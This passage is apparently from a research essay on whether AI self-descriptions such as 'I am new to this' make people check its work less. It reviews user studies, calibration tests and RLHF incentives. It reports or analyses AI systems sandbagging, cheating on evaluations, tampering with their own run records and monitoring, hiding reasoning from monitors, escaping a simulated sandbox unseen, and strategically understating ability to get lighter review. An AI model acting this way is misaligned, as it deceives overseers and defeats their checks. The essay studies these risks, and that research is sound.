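Many people never open a source, the most direct form of checking that researchers can log. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a scripted conversation with a chatbot about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three answers contained a factual error, and each answer came with two links to pages with accurate information. Participants earned a small bonus for every true-or-false question they got right afterwards, but 38 of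 the 57 opened no links.

One participant said they were satisfied with the chatbot "since it also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it". Links make checking easier, but they also seem to have made this person feel less need to check. An AI's account of its own uncertainty could reassure people in the same way.

The experiment mainly tested tone. Half of the participants got a chatbot that wrote like a medical expert, with statistics and technical terms, and the other half got a friendly one that used emojis and jokes. People loaded source pages more often with the friendly chatbot, but tone by itself had no significant effect on how many different links they opened, how often they agreed with the chatbot or how many questions they answered correctly. People with low health literacy, however, opened more links with the expert-sounding chatbot, perhaps because they found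 it harder to follow.

The difference in page loads is weak evidence. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, while the median participant loaded none. The statistical model assumes that the variance of the counts roughly equals their mean after accounting for the predictors, but the raw variance was about 16 times the mean, so the reported significance is probably overstated. Also, neither chatbot admitted any limitation. The study is more useful as a measure of how little people check when nothing prompts them to.

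People checked far more in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where participants had a search panel as well as links. The 192 participants, all US graduates without medical jobs, answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four. When the AI's answers expressed no uncertainty, people clicked a link on 56% of the questions and searched the web on 34%.

Three other groups saw the same answers with the model's uncertainty shown. One group saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain.

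People who saw the diagram checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of the questions and searched on 25%, both significantly less often than people who saw no uncertainty information. They also reported relying on the AI's answer more often (74% of questions, compared with 68%). The bar and the shading did not significantly reduce either kind of checking, but the shading increased agreement with the AI.

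Half of the AI's answers were right and each question had two possible answers, so we can calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers from their average rates of agreement and accuracy.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Right answers accepted (implied) | Wrong answers accepted (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 83% | 52% |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 77% | 54% |
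| For each step, in a diagram | 66.9% | 64.6% | 82% | 52% |
| For each word, as shading | 73.0% | 64.8% | 88% | 58% |

Agreement rose significantly with the shading, but no other difference in agreement or accuracy was significant. On these figures, the shading made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest that word-level cues reassure people about individual words. That reassurance can be misplaced, because the shading reflects how predictable each word was to the model, and a highly predictable word can still be part of a false sentence.

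The result for the group with the diagram is more puzzling, because these people opened far fewer sources than the group without uncertainty information but accepted about the same share of wrong answers. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram for "internal verification" in place of outside sources. If so, checking the diagram caught wrong answers about as well as checking the sources did.

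But the sources may not have helped much anyway. The questions were difficult, and one participant who described checking carefully on the web, and feeling very confident afterwards, got only half of them right. Skipping a check does little harm if the check rarely exposes an error, but it would do a lot of harm in the supplier report, where one look at the accounts would expose the inflated revenue. The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, even as they checked less.

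The form of the displays, rather than the uncertainty they showed, may have reduced the checking. The displays differed in form as well as in detail, and nobody saw the diagram without its percentages. A tidy layout of arguments for and against could make people feel that they had read enough, whatever numbers it contained. One participant who saw the diagram skipped the sources because the AI seemed "to summarize all key information", a reason that concerns the content rather than the uncertainty. The researchers varied the form deliberately, because they held that each level of detail needs its own method and display, so the experiment can't separate the effect of form from the effect of detail.

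A plain admission of doubt may lead people to check more. Kim and colleagues' participants reported searching the internet more often when an answer began with "I'm not sure". That phrase leaves the question open, whereas a diagram full of percentages can give the impression that someone has already dealt with the uncertainty.

### Asking the AI itself

People can also check an AI's answer by questioning the AI, and these questions are recorded in the conversation. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from one collection of chats that users had shared publicly and another of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. A language model classified each reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?"), challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and accepting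 if the user carried on without doing either.

In 368,644 of the pairs, the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without particular kinds of wording.

| Wording in the AI's answer | Requests for evidence, relative to acceptance | Objections, relative to acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
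| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.08 |

Suppose that when an answer has no uncertain wording, 100 users ask for evidence for every 700 who accept it. A ratio of 1.10 means that with uncertain wording, about 110 would ask for every 700 who accept. This difference is small, and the one for objections is smaller. Disclaimers were associated with many more requests for evidence and many more objections, but neither association was clearly stronger than the other.

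In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users asked for evidence more often (1.08) and objected less often (0.86) when the AI's wording was uncertain. Users may be less inclined to tell an AI it is wrong when it has already said it might be, which is the effect disclaimers are supposed to have between people. Alternatively, the AI may hedge when it lists possible causes of a fault, which users can test instead of disputing.

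None of these ratios shows that the wording caused the reply. An AI is more likely to hedge when a question is difficult or contested, and people would question more of those answers anyway, partly because more of them are wrong. The analysis adjusted for the topic and type of the opening request, the model, the length of the answer and its position in the conversation, but not for difficulty or whether the answer was correct. Confident wording also went with more objections, which is another reason not to read the table as a list of effects.

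A user's suspicion could also make the AI hedge. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. After objecting to one answer, users objected to the next 35% of the time, compared with 10% after accepting one. If a user has just corrected the AI twice, the AI may start to hedge in response, and the user's next objection would then count as a reply to the hedge, even though the suspicion came first.

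The records also leave out whatever users do outside the chat. A user who opens the source, finds that it supports the answer and moves on counts as accepting the answer, as does a user who never checked. A user who finds a mistake counts as challenging the answer only if they report it. If they leave without replying, they aren't counted at all, because the analysis includes only answers that got a reply. These ratios might therefore barely change even if a hedge sent thousands of people to a search engine.

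Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, since the answer comes from the system that made the claim, but the answers often gave users little else to check. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The collections may be missing some links that users could see, and the phrase-matching that found the appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time. Without a link, users have to search for a source instead of clicking through to it.

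### When objecting means more work

Acting on a suspected error also takes a reviewer time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,784 US crowdworkers and a task much like checking the supplier's revenue. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, which the worker marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the values and planted the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong values.

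Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they marked one incorrect. These workers objected to fewer wrong values but also to fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% in the raw data, with no difference after adjustment for the workers' characteristics). In signal detection terms, this looks like a higher criterion, c. Reviewers can be lenient out of sympathy for a beginner, but also because a form requires a written correction for every rejection and only a click for every approval.

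A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of the workers made no consistent difference. That is too small to show much about what people would do if missing an error could lose them a contract.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI overlooked fewer errors and were more accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But the researchers measured these attitudes and did not assign them, so the result doesn't show that a disclaimer would help by making everyone more sceptical. Sceptics may simply read tables more carefully, and a disclaimer that lowered someone's opinion of AI would not give them that habit. The students in Spain, whose low opinion of the "novice" aid did come from the experimenter, rejected more of its good suggestions as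 well as more of its bad ones.

Beck and colleagues also varied the AI's initial accuracy by making its first three values all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the rest. This had no significant effect on the seven tables that followed. Workers could only detect the early errors by reading the tables themselves, so some may never have noticed them.

### Looking without finding

Time spent on a task is a poor guide to whether the checking works. Beck and colleagues' workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong values and 55 seconds on tables with right ones. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their verdict was correct or not. The type of error made far more difference to whether they caught it. Workers caught 82% of values with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required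 understanding the reporting rules, and looking at the table for longer does not help someone who doesn't know those rules.

People can miss an error even when they know the rules and look in the right place. The clearest evidence comes from Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They trained engineering students to supervise a simulated space capsule's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault, and the students could confirm or reject its diagnosis. The readings they needed to check the diagnosis stayed hidden until they clicked on them, so the computer recorded every reading each student opened.

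In the first experiment, students opened just over 90% of the necessary readings on average. They did less of the necessary checking when a fault was complex and they had to intervene in the system and watch what happened to confirm it, especially if the aid would also carry out the repair. This fits the idea that people choose how much to check, since students cut back on the checks that took more effort.

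After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 students followed it. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

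A second experiment, with 88 students, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it, and they had done so in three different ways:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened all of them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was in fact much too low.
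- One had opened the readings, could report the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

The second group looked at the nitrogen flow but got it wrong. We can't tell from their answers whether they misread it at the time or misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis, and with only 11 people the proportions are rough. But a log of clicks would have recorded five of the 11 as thorough checkers.

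For a reviewer to catch an error, then, three things have to go right:

P(catch) = P(open the evidence) × P(notice the conflict, having opened it) × P(object, having noticed it)

An AI's self-described limitation can have different effects on whether people check its work, notice an error and object to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of reviewers open the supplier's accounts, 70% of those notice that the revenue doesn't match, and 90% of those object. About 38% of all reviewers then object. Now suppose the AI adds, "I am new to this and may have missed things", and 90% open the accounts. If 70% of those still notice the mismatch, but the line makes reviewers so indulgent that only 60% of those who notice it object, the overall share is still about 38%. A study that recorded only whether reviewers opened the accounts would show a 50% increase in checking, even though no more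 reviewers objected.

The warning "Please check important information" mainly addresses how much people verify. It may do little for reviewers who already open the accounts out of routine but no longer take in what they see. Repeating the warning could make reading it routine too.

Manzey and colleagues found that people checked an aid more closely after seeing it fail. Half of the students in the second experiment had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session, when the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure went on to open 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid gradually recovered as it diagnosed later faults correctly, but they kept checking just as closely.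 Three wrong values at the start made no difference to Beck and colleagues' workers, perhaps because they had no warning light to show them that the AI had failed. No students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment got a written warning instead of a real failure, so it is unclear how much a warning alone would have helped.

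## Whether models describe their limits truthfully

A warning about an AI's work helps a reviewer only if it reflects the actual work. Suppose the supplier report ends with "I may have missed problems with the citations," and one citation does fail to support its sentence. The warning looks apt, but a reviewer cannot tell from the wording why the AI wrote it.

The warning may be an accurate statement of limits, for example because the AI could not open two of the sources. It may be a stock phrase the AI would put under any report. It may be an honest misjudgement, in which the AI doubts correct parts of its work and trusts the inflated revenue figure. Or it may be strategic, meaning that the AI chose the words for their effect on the reviewer, by understating its ability or by disclosing a small weakness and omitting a large one.

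When an AI describes how likely a passage is to contain an error, its statement is honest if the chance it conveys to a reader matches the AI's own estimate. The statement is accurate if both match the actual chance.

| Case | How the three relate | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate statement | s ≈ b ≈ t | The passages it doubts are wrong about as often as its words suggest |
| Stock phrase | s ignores both b and t | The same words appear on easy and hard tasks |
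| Honest misjudgement | s ≈ b, but b is far from t | Its doubts fall in the wrong places, and it acts on them anyway |
| Deliberate understatement or selective disclosure | s departs from b to influence the reviewer | Its words change with what is at stake in the review, while its work and its own estimate stay the same |

An answer key gives the tester t, and readers can report s. The model's own estimate, b, is harder to measure, because asking the model for it produces another statement, which might have the same fault as the first. The model's behaviour, written reasoning and internal activity offer clues, but none of them reveals b with certainty, and a model may not hold one settled estimate. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's warnings are accurate much more easily than they can test why the model gave them.

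Selective disclosure is particularly hard to catch because everything the AI says can be true. If the AI doubts both the citation and the revenue but mentions only the citation, someone who checks the warning will find it correct. The result looks the same as in the earlier example, where the AI hedged on three trivial details but not on the revenue because it had no doubt about the revenue. The company loses the same amount in both cases, but the developer has a different problem to fix. The model in the earlier example needs better judgement, which a model that hides its doubts may already have.

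### What developers ask for

The leading developers say they want their models to be candid. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The word "does" matters for agents because it extends the duty from facts about the world to the agent's account of its own work.

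In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version of the spec with the old one and welcomed a new section requiring models to make their actions legible and flag any evidence of compromised oversight. OpenAI also warns there against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Even a true preface would seem to go against that warning if the AI wrote it to make a reviewer more lenient.

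OpenAI moved the instruction to control and communicate side effects down to a level that users can override, which could make reports less complete. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may change little in practice. The change could affect review because the person who gives the instructions is often not the person who checks the result. An analyst could tell an agent to leave side effects out of its summary, and the manager who approves the work would not know that anything was missing.

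*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a line from Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which the company calls a constitution: "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Applied to self-description, this would mean that Claude describes its limits the same way whether or not it expects anyone to check. Both documents describe the developers' aims, and only tests can show how close the models come to meeting them.

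### Knowing what it doesn't know

A common test is calibration. A model is calibrated if the claims it calls 80% certain are right about 80% of the time. Subtracting the share of claims it got right from its average stated confidence gives a positive number if the model overstates its reliability and a negative number if it understates it. For example, a model that says it is 50% sure but is right 80% of the time has a gap of −30 points, which means it understates its reliability, whatever the cause.

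Calibration alone doesn't make a warning useful. In the earlier set of 100 outputs, 20 are wrong. An AI that attached "I am 80% sure" to every output would be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help a reviewer find the errors, because the correct outputs would carry the same statement.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures something simpler: whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Its AA-Omniscience test consists of factual questions on many topics. The hallucination rate is how often a model guessed instead of declining, out of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The OpenAI figures below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last column illustrates the result if every model knew 60 answers in 100.

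| Model | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 3% |

The effort settings differed and the firm published the two sets of results about three weeks apart, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. A model's guessing rate determines how much a reviewer can rely on an answer that comes without a warning. A model with a 4% rate probably knows the answer when it gives one, but if the rate is 59%, the lack of an "I don't know" is only weak evidence that the model knows.

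Knowing more facts doesn't seem to make a model better at recognising what it doesn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra gave more correct answers than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but it guessed far more than either Gemini model. The ability to hold back from guessing can improve separately, and that improvement can matter a good deal. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the firm's overall index to fewer hallucinations.

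However, a model can lower its guessing rate by declining questions it could have answered, so a low rate does not prove accurate self-knowledge. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100, guesses wrongly on 20 of the other 40, and declines the rest. Its guessing rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it also declines 20 questions it could have answered, the rate falls to 20 out of 60, or 33%, although the model is no better at spotting its own ignorance. This false modesty would show up only as a drop in correct answers, so the guessing rate needs to be read alongside the number of correct answers.

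These are also short factual questions, and a model that declines to answer one about history may still hedge badly in a ten-page report. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle game, GPT-4.1's uncertainty had little to do with where it went wrong, an example of honest misjudgement.

### An agent's account of its own work

When an agent writes "I ran the tests and they all passed", it describes its own actions, and a reader can often check the claim against a log. A truthful summary also has to cover what the agent skipped, could not test or failed to finish.

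An impossible task is a good test of whether a model admits its limits, because the only truthful report is that it could not do the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, accidentally created such a task when it misconfigured a test of hacking skills. AISI says the model kept trying to cheat, so persistently that it triggered a security alert. AISI built a monitor to count such attempts across its evaluations, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

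Asking an agent directly is not a safe substitute for reading its log. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to re-create an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during another AISI evaluation, tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. In the simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

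That study is about harm, and the researchers didn't ask the model to describe its limitations. But a reviewer who asks an agent "Did you check the revenue against the accounts?" also relies on what a model says matching what it does. The researchers recommend treating the bad conduct as the important evidence, regardless of any mention of simulation in the model's reasoning. A reviewer could reasonably do the same and give more weight to what an agent did than to its summary.

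Models also commonly leave out facts without intending to hide them. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to omit key facts from its answers. Nothing suggests that it was hiding them. Anyone looking for selective disclosure will first have to sort through many ordinary omissions like these.

Most recorded failures overstate rather than understate what a model knows or can do. A wrong guess implies knowledge the model lacks, and a successful cheat looks like skill. About half of the models in *Curbside Chatbots* almost never disclosed that they were not qualified to give medical advice. Part of this imbalance must come from what testers look for, though. Almost any benchmark marks down a confident wrong answer, but a model loses no marks for calling itself a beginner and then producing excellent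 work. False modesty could therefore be fairly common without leaving much of a record.

### What strategic modesty would require

To use modesty as a way past review, an AI would need a goal that passing the review serves, some idea of how the reviewer will react, and enough control over how it presents itself to act on that idea without revealing what it is doing. There is some evidence on each of these.

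An agent's goal of getting approval doesn't have to be sinister, because if a task counts as finished once someone approves it, getting approval is part of the task. The cheating in AISI's evaluations shows that models sometimes pursue a pass at the expense of the work it is supposed to certify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at aiming for whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's view of a new model, and a model can please graders or sound modest because training rewarded it, without planning to. OpenAI's reports about its agents are more direct evidence of an aim to avoid scrutiny. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AI monitoring, some of those agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of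 OpenAI's internal workloads.

Models have also come to distinguish tests from real use more often, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said the same of its newer models, which may then give the answers evaluators expect. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. In Anthropic's own audits, the figure for the same model was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cheema explains that Anthropic uses a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if the model's internal activity links its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way those choices went. The 43% could include both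 transcripts in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test and transcripts in which it played down its abilities.

A model that can detect a reviewer can't necessarily predict what will make that reviewer more lenient. To use modesty as a way to escape scrutiny, it would have to predict that modesty leads to lighter checking, and the experiments on people give little reason to expect that. Spain's students agreed less often with the "novice" aid, and users in Biswas and Lin's chat records objected more often after a disclaimer, so the tactic might well attract scrutiny. But a model could still use it if it had learned to expect it to work, and it has presumably been trained on a great deal of human writing in which people humble themselves to disarm criticism.

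*Curbside Chatbots* found that models described themselves as unqualified more often when answering patients than when answering clinicians. As in the last row of the table of four cases, the wording changed while the task stayed the same. The likely explanation is harmless, because patients need the warning more. So a change in wording between audiences doesn't by itself show that a model is being strategic. A tester would also need to know what the model gains from the change.

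### Control over what the reasoning shows

Any chatbot can write "I am new to this" on request. A model that deliberately misdescribed its limits would have more difficulty keeping its motive out of the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which developers monitor. In March 2026 this looked like a serious obstacle, because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained.

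By December AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models still had difficulty keeping the content out over tens of thousands of words. The finding applies only to models explicitly told to do this, and AISI has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use.

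The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this kind of control, and that better base models can do more without writing any reasoning down. When AISI tested that ability, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model tested managed problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding to open a report with a humble sentence surely takes less thought, so a model could probably do it without a trace in its written reasoning.

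Monitoring a model's actions instead of its writing would not fill the gap. AISI tested whether models could break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A misleading preface would be even harder for such a monitor to catch, because writing a preface is a normal action.

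Some evidence is more reassuring. When OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with their own records, their reasoning showed it, and the evaluation group METR found no sign that any of them had successfully tampered with that reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but modest wording is easy to hide and needs little reasoning.

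Candour about facts and openness about reasoning also seem to be separate traits. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon, which had the lowest guessing rate of the five models above, as harder to monitor than its predecessors. During one test it wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts. If a model readily admits that it doesn't know a date or a name, a reviewer can infer little about whether it would disclose a weakness that might keep it from being approved.

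### Sandbagging

The closest behaviour researchers have studied is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation. According to the law firm CMS's summary in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's position at the end of 2025 was that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years by then. But none of the systems that led the field in late 2026 existed at the time, and AISI now reports that monitoring has become harder.

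Sandbagging is hard to identify, as strategic modesty would be, because a model that can't solve a problem and a model that won't solve it give the same wrong answer and may apologise in the same way. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an auditing game it used to evaluate ten methods of telling the two apart. If a tester finds a prompt that gets the model to solve the problem, the model's earlier "I can't do this" was inaccurate, but it might still have been an honest misjudgement.

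Anthropic treats sandbagging as a live risk. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that it could probably limit the harm from sandbagging. It also lists reasons why it might be wrong, among them that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. (This is itself a self-described limitation, and a specific enough one to tell an outside reviewer where to look.)

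Strategic modesty requires less of a model than sandbagging does, because the model can do its best work and understate its quality by changing a single sentence. Sandbagging makes the work itself worse, and a tester can measure the shortfall. Tests for sandbagging look for hidden ability, so they would not detect strategic modesty.

None of the research described here shows a model choosing on its own to sound modest so that people check its work less closely. The separate parts of this behaviour have appeared to some degree, mostly in tests where researchers gave the model instructions or set up the situation, but nobody has shown them together. This is only limited reassurance, because none of these studies was looking for the behaviour. Finding that a model undersells good work would not prove it, since a stock phrase or an honest misjudgement would look the same. Researchers would have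 to show that a model rates its work more highly than its words suggest, and that it sounds more modest when a lighter check would serve its goal.

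## How training can reward or punish modest self-description

A model can learn to write humble prefaces without planning to influence its reviewers. Developers train chatbots partly on how graders score their answers. If graders give higher scores to reports that open with "I am new to this", training will make the line more common, whether or not it is true. If they give lower scores, the line will become rare, even in reports where readers should have the warning.

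### From a grader's preference to a model's habit

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Graders read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to give higher scores to the kinds of answer graders choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The grader may also be another AI model. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of how easily AI judges change their verdicts, describes such judges as central to both grading and reward modelling.

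Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula to link scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a grader chooses A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Rearranging this gives the gap in scores that matches a given share of wins:

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Suppose graders compare pairs of equally good reports, and one report in each pair has the preface. If the report with the preface wins 55% of the time, the reward model learns to add ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, to the score of a report that has it. This preference changes the result of only one comparison in 20, so a grader might never notice having it.

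Developers don't want the model to chase the score at any cost, so training also penalises it for moving away from how it wrote before. In the ideal case, the result is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

π_ref(y) is the probability that the model gave answer y before this stage of training, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and r(y) is the answer's score. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β gives the score more influence over the final probabilities.

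With β at 0.1, if a preface adds 0.20 to the reward, training multiplies the odds that the model writes it by e², or about 7.4. If the model previously wrote the preface in 10% of its reports, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, or about 45% of reports. If the preface instead wins only 45% of comparisons, its use falls to about 1.5% of reports.

| β | Use of the preface after training, if it wins 55% | Use of the preface after training, if it wins 45% |
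|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 0.2% |

The graders are the same in every row, and only the strength of the training differs. Stronger training can turn a slight tendency into a near-universal habit.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse these steps for a different habit, agreeing with a user's false belief. Some of their results apply to any habit. A model that never writes the preface won't start, because this kind of training reweights what the model already does. Whether a habit becomes more or less common can also depend on how strong the training is. Weak training favours habits that score better on average, while strong training favours whatever appears in the very highest-scoring answers. A preface that scores worse on average could therefore still spread under strong training if a few of the best-scoring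 reports included it.

They also tested the mechanism. For each question that came with a user's mistaken belief, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show whether graders favour modesty.

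### What a truthful hedge would need

A reward that made hedges truthful would have to treat them differently on right and wrong answers. Let t be the chance that an answer is wrong, g_R the change in score from adding a hedge to a right answer, and g_W the change from adding one to a wrong answer. On average, hedging changes the score by

(1 − t) × g_R + t × g_W

If a hedge lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.1 and raises the reward for a wrong one by 0.4, hedging increases the expected reward only when the chance of error is above 20%. A model trained on this reward would score highest by hedging the answers above that threshold and stating the others plainly.

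If training penalizes hedging on both right and wrong answers, the model scores best by never hedging, even when it is unsure, which encourages false confidence. If training rewards hedging on both, the model scores best by hedging everything, and this empty modesty doesn't help a reviewer find the errors.

A grader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones (a d′ of zero) can only produce the last two patterns, because their reaction to a hedge can't depend on whether the answer is right. Poor error detection therefore lets errors through in the work under review and also trains the next model to hedge for its effect on graders.

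In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models score plain and hedged answers. They took right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and began some of them with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should follow the truthful pattern, scoring a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

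All five scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones significantly more often than the reverse. They also penalised hedges on right answers. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained on these scores would get little reward for expressing doubt, even when the doubt was justified.

In a second test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, the top-scoring label would be "high" for right answers and "low" for wrong ones. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best reward model and practically zero for the worst.

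### Which way human graders lean

The penalty seems to start with people. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengthening words 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain statement with an average score would beat a hedged one with an average score more than 99% of the time.

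The reward model scored plain statements well above emphatic ones. The human choices in the study's data fit this, since strengthening words were slightly more common in the texts that people rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). The annotators' bias was therefore against doubt rather than in favour of emphasis. A model trained on such choices would learn to leave out hedges without needing to add phrases like "I am certain".

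Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied tone and error detection together. They had several models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". The cautious version is similar to claimed inexperience, although the instruction shaped the whole answer instead of adding a label. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and another marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

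Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in default-tone answers, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer facts to get wrong. These comparisons exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

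The cautious tone seems to have made crowdworkers more willing to object, but the result doesn't show that they got better at finding errors. They marked each answer as a whole as containing a factual error or not, and the researchers compared the overall rates. If crowdworkers mark more of the hesitant answers, their rate will be closer to the true one even if some of the answers they mark are correct.

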